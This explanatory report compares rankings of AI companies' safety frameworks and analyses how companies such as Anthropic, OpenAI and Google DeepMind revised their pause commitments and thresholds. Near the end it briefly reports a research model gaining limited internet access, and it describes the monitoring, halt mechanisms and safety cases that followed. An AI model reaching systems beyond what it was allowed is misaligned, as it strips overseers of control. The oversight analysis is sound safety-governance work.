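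Every company also scored below 25 percent for setting a risk tolerance. None stated a limit that combined a probability with a severity, and hardly any explained how they had chosen their limits or whom they had consulted. Anterola and colleagues similarly observed in July 2026 that companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, which lets a company claim that its safety commitments are similar to its competitors' no matter what it releases.

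Companies offered even less to address the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes. The median score for measures against this loss of control was 6 percent, and the leading companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Independent oversight was also rare. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on whether they promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

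### The peer ceiling

Since no company did well overall, Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment that any company had made on each criterion. They call this the peer ceiling. With two companies and three equally important criteria, it would work like this:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
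| Company B | 10 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Peer ceiling | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

Company A could raise its score from 40 to 60 by adopting Company B's existing approach to the second criterion.

Stelling and colleagues report a ceiling of 51 percent for the twelve real companies, almost three times the median. Many of the best commitments came from companies that do not build the most capable models. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. Amazon described its security measures in nearly three pages. Naver promised to test its models every three months, or whenever their performance had increased sixfold. Cohere came last overall but had the clearest process for deciding which risks to prioritise.

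The ceiling, which combines the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, is good evidence that some companies could reasonably make stronger promises, but weaker evidence that one company could keep all of them. Stelling and colleagues point out that a practice might not transfer from one company to another, and that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to act on them. Taking the highest scores also tends to select ones that were too generous, which pushes the ceiling up.

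The ceilings were 75 percent for governance, 54 percent for risk treatment, 47 percent for risk identification, and 28 percent for risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could improve their governance by adopting methods that banks and nuclear operators already use, such as risk committees and internal audits. Good methods for setting and measuring AI risk limits may not exist yet.

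However, the 28 percent figure appears to be a mistake. It matches OpenAI's score for risk analysis, the highest of any company, but the true ceiling must be higher because Meta and others beat OpenAI on some of the criteria. The study's detailed scores give a ceiling of about 39 percent for risk analysis, which would raise the overall ceiling to about 54 percent. The gap between the median and the ceiling for risk analysis would then be 22 points instead of 11. This is still the smallest gap of the four, so the explanation may be right, but companies could learn more from each other about risk analysis than the published figure implies.

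### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had made certain commitments, but they acknowledge that they could not judge the quality of those commitments. A company could earn marks for a clear capability threshold that was far too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for promising an outside audit, even if it then hired auditors who knew little about AI. To detect such problems, the scorers would have needed internal documents and evidence of how well the safeguards worked.

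A low score could also be misleading if a company did more than it wrote down. Stelling and colleagues reply that their criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score probably means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, goes further. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an unscored critique of five companies' documents from April 2025, argues that the gaps reflect real inadequacies in the companies' plans. That may well be true, but public documents alone can't establish it. The scores are much better evidence of what the public could hold a company to than of what its staff do.

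Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. A 2023 review by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Anthropic 82 percent and Amazon 58 percent against the British government's list. In this later study they scored 34 and 18 percent, mainly because it asked for practices that other industries had developed over decades. The study calls this benchmark "aspirational".

They chose it because the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other companies that could cause disasters. They also note that their criteria overlap with parts of the EU's Code of Practice, and that many match practices that experts widely supported in a 2023 survey. These are good reasons to use the criteria, but they do not determine how high a framework should score. The study has no pass mark, so a score of 34 percent cannot by itself show that a framework is inadequate.

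Vague wording lowers a company's score. A company that says it "may consider" pausing development scores lower than one that says it "will" pause. xAI, for instance, wrote in its framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, which does not commit it to doing so.

One defence of such wording is that nobody yet knows which safeguards will work. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has argued that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Firm promises can also be expensive, since California can now fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

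Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework meant mainly to help a company's staff learn. But they object that outsiders cannot hold a company to such wording, and lawmakers increasingly expect frameworks to make that possible. On some criteria, they also give credit for independent audits, which could show what a company does even if its public promises are loose. This seems a reasonable compromise, although a cautious company could lose marks just for being honest about what it doesn't know.

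It is unclear how closely another team's scores would match. The two reviewers checked their colleagues' existing scores, so the study did not measure how often people would agree if they scored the same passage separately. An earlier table, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), allows a rough comparison. Part of the institute's July 2025 index, it used very similar criteria and the same weights for the main categories. It gave Meta 69 percent for risk modelling and OpenAI 36 percent, but Stelling and colleagues later gave them 41 and 18 percent. Neither company revised its framework during the study (only xAI and Google DeepMind did). Stricter scorers or small changes to the criteria could explain the difference.

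Governance scores were more stable. Anthropic scored 48 percent in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) and 49 percent in the later study, and Meta scored 15 percent in both. Raters probably find it easier to agree on whether a company has a risk committee than on how well it has modelled a risk.

Small differences in overall score therefore mean very little. Anthropic beat OpenAI by one point. If the researchers had left out governance, OpenAI would have led by about three points, and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, would have dropped from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

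G42's place deserves particular caution because SaferAI helped to write its framework. Even well-intentioned people are likely to approve of a document that follows their own ideas about risk management. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them. They gave G42 only 7 percent for setting a risk tolerance, so they did not favour it everywhere. It would still have been better for someone outside SaferAI to score that framework.

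### Scoring the 2026 frameworks

Anthropic's first-place score in the study is also out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The researchers disclose this but did not rescore the company.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers the replacement. Its reviewers found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. They credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits, and urged it to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk. Stelling and colleagues had found similar weaknesses in the 2025 versions. But the index uses letter grades and far fewer criteria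 for frameworks than they did, so readers cannot use it to work out how many points any company has gained or lost.

*Silent Revision* (2026) sorts a framework's individual commitments into categories instead of judging how good they are. A sentence counts as a commitment if its subject is the company or one of its staff and it either contains a verb such as "will", "intend" or "may" or describes a current practice. Coders then record what the commitment concerns, such as when the company must run a test, who outside the company takes part, or what the company must do after a bad result. The researchers fixed the final rules on 3 September 2026, and second coders had to apply only those rules. This leaves less room for personal judgment than deciding whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 percent. But "we may pause" and "we will pause" both count as commitments, so a simple count would miss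 a difference that Stelling and colleagues treat as important.

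## Why do broader safety rankings of the same companies disagree?

Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written in their frameworks. Other evaluators also consider how companies test their models, what harm their products have done and how much they tell the public. These broader rankings often put the same companies in a different order, partly because they measure different things and partly because of how evaluators weight their criteria and handle missing evidence.

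### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published its AI Safety Index since 2024. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. They used public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey of the companies, five of which responded.

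Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then graded the evidence. The Future of Life Institute assigned them to domains that matched their expertise and let them decide how to weight the indicators in each domain. It averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight to get an overall score. An A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F.

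| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
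| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, which outscored the rest mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential safety, so an evaluator who started from existing laws might have left it out.

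OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment for the breadth of its testing, although it disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. For the flagship models that the reviewers considered, no company had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people cause harm. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. xAI failed on current harms after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to generate sexual images of children.

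### What other scorecards measure

AI Lab Watch is a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries that future AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Stein-Perlman (2025) lists actions that companies could take to improve safety and collects public information on whether they are taking them. One category covers planning for the possibility that dangerous abilities arrive soon and that AI is hard to make safe. Google DeepMind scored 26 percent on it, Anthropic 14 percent and OpenAI zero. Stein-Perlman does not "feel great about the numbers" and regards the site mostly as a collection of information, according to the announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. The site was last updated in September 2025.

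The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. The average score was 41. IBM scored highest, at 95, while Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Mistral 18 and xAI 14.

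A company earns a point for disclosing information, even if it reflects badly on the company. On some indicators, it can also earn the point by saying that it lacks the information and naming who has it. DeepSeek finished one point ahead of Meta, partly because it disclosed the hardware and time it used for training, but it was well behind Meta on the AI Safety Index.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

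The comparison between Meta and Google DeepMind depends heavily on what the evaluator looked at:

| What the evaluator scored | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments in the framework's text (SaferAI) | 20% | 21% |
| Public evidence of safety actions (AI Lab Watch) | 20% | 5% |
| Six domains of safety practice (AI Safety Index) | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| Disclosure (Foundation Model Transparency Index) | 41 | 31 |

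Meta leads by only one point in the first row, while DeepMind leads by more in the other rows. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that Meta made more explicit commitments to threat modeling and to monitoring its models after release. DeepMind lost marks for loose phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The broader scorecards also cover safety research and companies' published reports on individual models. DeepMind may therefore rank higher on those scorecards because it has a better record, even if Meta's commitments are clearer.

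That can't be the whole explanation, because the AI Safety Index grades frameworks in a separate domain, and DeepMind scored higher than Meta there too, with a C to Meta's C-. The reviewers had newer versions of the frameworks and could use their own judgment about what mattered. They praised DeepMind for tying its security levels to a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. They thought Meta's threat modelling was strong but its treatment of chemical and biological risks was inadequate. A reviewer could decide that this gap outweighed several strengths, whereas SaferAI's researchers had fixed the weight of each criterion.

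### How weights change the order

Even evaluators who agree on every fact can rank companies differently. Suppose Company A scores 80 on governance and 40 on testing, while Company B scores 50 and 65:

| Weights | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Governance 50%, testing 50% | 60 | 57.5 |
| Governance 30%, testing 70% | 52 | 60.5 |

Company A leads as long as governance counts for more than about 45 percent of the total. An evaluator who thinks good governance leads to good testing might choose a higher weight, and one who thinks governance documents are mostly for show might choose a lower one. Both choices are defensible, so it helps to know whether a company would keep its rank under both.

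An index can also give a topic more weight by including more indicators for it. Every indicator on the Foundation Model Transparency Index is worth one point, but 12 of the 100 concern how a company acquires its data, while ten concern the model's risks and the measures that reduce them. OpenAI earned seven of those ten points and Google earned three, yet Google scored higher overall, 41 to 35, partly because it disclosed more about its data. For a reader mainly interested in dangerous abilities, those ten points are probably a better place to start than the total.

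The order of the top three companies on the AI Safety Index hardly depends on how the domains are weighted, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as DeepMind's. Lower rankings depend more on the weights. Alibaba Cloud did much better than Meta on current harms but worse in four other domains, and both failed on existential safety. Judging by the published letter grades, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if current harms counted for about 40 percent of the overall score instead of 17 percent.

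### Grade boundaries

OpenAI's score of 2.28 in the summer 2026 report is just below 2.3, the value of a C+, and the institute rounds down. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), gave OpenAI a 2.31 and a C+. A drop of 0.03 points on a scale that runs to 4.3 therefore lowered its grade. However, the summer 2026 report lists OpenAI's grade as a C in the results table and a C+ in the text beside it.

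Rounding to the nearest grade instead would raise the grades of six of the nine companies. Anthropic would get a B- and OpenAI a C+, and only Mistral would still fail. One of the institute's key findings is that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. That finding depends on the rounding rule, although all three scores are very low.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences in the same way. In the December 2025 edition, the companies in the middle of the table had such similar scores that a small change could move one several places. Meta has since risen from sixth to fourth.

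### How much would another panel agree?

The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely they agreed. Not all seven reviewers graded every domain. Suppose four of them graded one of OpenAI's domains. If one had given it a B- instead of a C, the domain's score would have risen by 0.175 and the company's overall score by 0.03, enough to raise its overall grade to a C+.

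Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but the institute could protect it and still publish the number of reviewers and the range of grades for each domain. The institute concedes a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping grades consistent. Its absolute grading standards should at least reduce differences between reviewers.

Agreement between scorers is much easier to check for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator, and they agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 scores. That result is good but less impressive than it sounds, because the first round of scores averaged about 31 out of 100, and two scorers awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed 57 percent of the time. Scorers can also agree more easily on yes-or-no questions about disclosure than on the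 quality of a company's plan for existential safety.

### Missing answers

Missing information seems to be a bigger problem than disagreement. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their first scores, the companies corrected or added to their disclosures, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers had to prepare averaged 25.

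Some of that gap arose because companies revealed things that outsiders could not have found. Companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether a company publishes a change log. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. This difference is much smaller than the twofold gap in total scores, so both explanations are probably partly right.

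The same problem affects the AI Safety Index. Companies could use its survey to describe policies they had not published, including those on whistleblowing. The five companies that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, took the first five places. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four that did not respond. xAI had answered for earlier editions, and its failure to respond this time may have contributed to its fall from fourth place to seventh, though it also had serious incidents.

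Answering is also one of the ten indicators under information sharing. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, answering would be worth up to 0.07 points overall. Z.ai answered and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, so this indicator alone could have decided which of them came fifth.

Even a full set of answers would leave evaluators relying on what companies choose to reveal. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found this limit in all the company scorecards it reviewed. The institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It left out spending on protecting models from theft because companies rarely disclose it, even though this spending matters a great deal for safety.

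### Is the institute a neutral judge?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its president, Max Tegmark, used the December 2025 results to argue that the industry lacks regulation, according to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025). The institute also organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, though a company could have sound safety practices and still reject the ban.

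The institute defends its ranking by saying that outside experts assign the grades. It says it chose these reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that its staff searched for evidence in the same way for every company. It also gives reviewers background on Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies by Western habits of disclosure. This is a reasonable defence of the grades, but it doesn't address the institute's choice of domains, indicators and reviewers. At least one reviewer leads an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

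The survey and the superintelligence statement probably have little direct effect on the ranking. Under equal weights, they together account for about 3 percent of the overall score, or at most 0.14 points, which is smaller than any of the gaps between the top four companies. The institute's views have more effect on how harsh the index looks, since it chose to make existential safety a sixth of the total.

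Academic evaluators have interests to declare too. A leader of the Foundation Model Transparency Index helped write the EU's Code of Practice, and another researcher left the project for a job at Google in October 2025. The team disclosed both and says it had finalized the scores before the researcher left.

### Shared evidence

The rankings are also less independent of each other than they look. For its domain on safety frameworks, the institute adopted SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI's staff supplied, but its own reviewers did all the scoring. For existential safety, it used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research and added newer papers and companies that the site did not cover.

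If SaferAI's staff overlooked a weakness in a framework, the institute's reviewers might therefore overlook it too. Their shared conclusion that frameworks lack numerical thresholds is weaker evidence than it would be if each group had gathered its own data. But the reviewers did not just copy SaferAI's conclusions, since they ranked DeepMind's framework above Meta's.

### Do ratings change what companies do?

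Companies sometimes publish more because of a rating. In 2024, the Foundation Model Transparency Index asked companies to submit their own reports for the first time. The companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. The 2025 edition also prompted some companies to describe how they protect their models from theft. Most had said nothing about this before, despite promising the White House that they would invest in such security.

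Much of this progress did not last. The average score fell to 41 in 2025, although the researchers had also made the test harder and left only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. Some companies clearly became more secretive. For example, OpenAI stopped naming its supplier of computing power, and AI21 Labs stopped saying how much data it had used. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Companies that dislike their scores can also stop cooperating, and the share that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

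Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid ranking at the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46.

It is harder to find evidence that ratings make companies behave more safely. One rough test is to compare the summer 2026 grades with those from a year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025):

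| Company | Safety frameworks, 2025 to 2026 | Current harms, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C to B- | B- to B- |
| OpenAI | C to C+ | B to C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ to C | C+ to C |
| Meta | D+ to C- | D+ to D- |
| xAI | D+ to D | D+ to F |

Four of the five companies improved their grades for frameworks, but none improved on current harms. This is consistent with ratings mainly improving companies' documents, but there are other explanations. Legal deadlines in Europe and the United States gave companies a strong reason to write fuller frameworks. In 2026, the institute also added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the harms domain, which probably lowered some grades.

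Researchers have better evidence from environmental ratings. In *Shamed and Able* (2007), Chatterji and Toffel studied more than 650 American firms while a major rating agency was extending its coverage to new companies. Poorly rated firms improved their environmental performance most when they could do so cheaply. They also tended to cut their toxic emissions more than other firms did, according to Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015). Good ratings may have the opposite effect. A study of the same agency's early ratings, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022), found that firms with favourable ratings went on to perform worse.

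The cheapest way for an AI company to improve its rating is usually to publish a better document. Rewriting a framework might take a few people several weeks, whereas protecting a model from skilled thieves could be very expensive and delay its release. If AI companies respond to ratings as the polluters did, they will probably improve their paperwork first. Researchers could compare polluters' ratings with their emissions because American factories have to report toxic emissions to the government. AI companies do not yet publish any comparable measure of the danger from their models, so it would be hard to tell whether anything besides the paperwork had changed.

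## When a company rewrites its framework, has the standard fallen?

Companies often rewrite their frameworks, and it can be hard to tell an improvement from an excuse. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of safety tests three days late. Its policy required tests every three months, but that October it published a new version that required them every six. Anthropic disclosed the lapse and said it made the change to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. This is a good reason, since two careful rounds a year may reveal more than four hasty ones, but a company that merely found the deadline inconvenient could have made the same change and given the same reason.

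### Why frameworks have to change

When Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, language models did little except chat. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own, as Anthropic (2026) noted when announcing the policy's third version. A framework unchanged since 2023 would have missed the risks that came with these abilities.

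Companies also discover that they have put a threshold in the wrong place. Anthropic originally planned to require stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without help. In 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, was not dangerous enough to need those safeguards, and began treating it as a reason for further testing instead.

A company often learns most about a threshold when one of its models is about to cross it, which is also when the company has the most to gain from moving the threshold. Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that run its models, and it activated ASL-3 the same month. Anthropic said the main danger was large numbers of people misusing an unguarded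 model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by a few employees. The argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year before activating the standard.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its models improved faster than it could put the necessary safety procedures in place. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still promised to "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not show that the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped that general promise on 24 February 2026.

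| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Restrict deployment and further scaling | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or until it matches competitors that all have strong safeguards |
| Theft of models by governments | A stricter security standard for future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | First threshold at the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher | One threshold, at the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one |
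| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models had arrived before they finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly on safety than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that reaching the highest of its security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

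The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an "escape clause" in a footnote. In 2023 it allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had therefore made its commitment to pause conditional on its competitors' behaviour more than a year before removing it.

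Critics still saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. A pause would also have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They think a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model anyway is unlikely to have the same effect.

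They nevertheless came to view the revision more favourably. If Anthropic had kept the promise but expected to use the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that each new model added little risk. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do, along with more information about its models. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards and had promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did.

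Both sides have a point because the revision strengthened some requirements and weakened others. Anthropic now has to disclose more about its risks. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must also approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. But Anthropic promises less about what it will do if the risk is too high. A reader who mainly wanted the policy to stop a dangerous release has good reason to think the standard fell.

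### Redefining a threshold

Smaller revisions can matter as much as a rewrite. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the threshold for automated AI research at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of improvement in AI as a whole, not just the productivity of researchers. In July, version 3.4 added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

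Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while a shortage of chips halves it. The overall pace stays the same, so no model crosses the threshold. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives little reason to expect runaway self-improvement, which is what it wants to detect. But if the shortage ended, the pace could double quickly without any prior warning from the threshold.

Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must get outside review of any Risk Report that it has significantly redacted, and its promises about delaying models begin to apply. In both clarifications, Anthropic chose the reading that is harder to meet, which may postpone these duties. It described the April change as mostly a clarification, and readers who skipped the details could easily have missed its effect.

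Some of the other changes made the policy stricter. Since April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the policy does not cover. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had already given up its general promise to pause, so although the decision is a good sign about its intentions, outsiders could not have relied on the policy to predict it.

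### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework, in May 2024, that it might pause deployment or development if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. In February 2025, it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It reasoned, much as Anthropic later did, that protections reduce the risk to society only if all the relevant developers use them.

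Google DeepMind also broadened its framework in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation and dealing more fully with misalignment and with models used inside the company. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it credit for these additions but urged it to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". They also could not tell which internal body, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. An evaluator who only counted the topics covered would miss both of these concerns.

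xAI published its framework as a draft in February 2025 and later removed thresholds that had appeared there. Removing a threshold usually looks like a clear case of weakening, but its importance depends on what would have happened when a model crossed it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure connecting its remaining thresholds to decisions about release, which made them "effectively non-binding". Restoring the old thresholds would do little good unless xAI also said what it would do when a model reached them.

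The institute concluded that four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined frameworks across the industry. The finding groups quite different changes together, since Anthropic removed a general promise while OpenAI added a conditional exception. It also doesn't cover the pauses of late 2026, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

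### OpenAI's competitor clause and its pauses

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Critics took the clause as further evidence that OpenAI was lowering its standards to release models faster. The conditions don't allow OpenAI to simply match a rival's weaker safeguards, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

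OpenAI then made its rules stricter in 2026, after becoming concerned about its own systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a security incident involving the AI firm Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

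The company also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity, an expense it would have little reason to take on if it only wanted a better-looking document.

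OpenAI's framework called for halting further development at the Critical level until safeguards met a specified standard. OpenAI let some Astra training continue under its strictest security controls and kept many other tasks paused. This may be a sensible way to apply the rule, but OpenAI both set the new controls and decided which work satisfied them.

OpenAI paused a second time when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. During that pause it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

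OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the company can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptable. It requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The earlier review addresses a weakness, since a model can do damage inside a company long before any customer uses it.

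OpenAI still has a lot of discretion. It said in September that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which gave outsiders no way to check whether it had restarted too soon. It also decides how convincing a safety case must be. In the summer, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews its safeguards. OpenAI's practice became considerably stricter in 2026, but it could relax most of the new rules by itself.

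### What if every company follows its competitors?

A competitor clause that seems reasonable in one company's framework can do harm when several companies adopt one. Suppose three companies' safeguards stop 95, 90 and 80 percent of attempts to misuse their models, and each company may lower its safeguards to match its weakest rival. All three could end up at 80 percent. If a new company entered with safeguards that stopped only 40 percent, all three could drop to 40 percent without violating their own frameworks.

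OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would slow this process, but the company could still drop from 95 percent to 81 percent in the first step. A firm minimum is a better defence, and Anthropic's commitment to keep its ASL-3 protections provides one, although it does not cover the stronger safeguards that future models may need.

Companies can also write clauses to push standards up. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained catastrophic risk, it promises to match their overall protection and to delay its own models until it can. But this condition is hard to meet. If there were five such competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80 percent chance of getting good enough evidence about each, it would have only a 33 percent chance of getting it about all five. Companies with similar clauses might also wait for each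 other indefinitely.

The main defence of competitor clauses is that a company that stops alone may not make the world safer. Anthropic repeated this argument in June 2026, when it called for a way to pause AI development collectively. It warned that a unilateral slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

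Suppose two companies each attract 100 would-be attackers a year. The careful company stops 95 percent of them and its rival stops 80 percent, so 25 attackers in total get help. If the careful company withdraws its model and all its attackers move to the rival, 40 get help. Withdrawing would reduce the total only if fewer than 25 of the careful company's 100 attackers moved.

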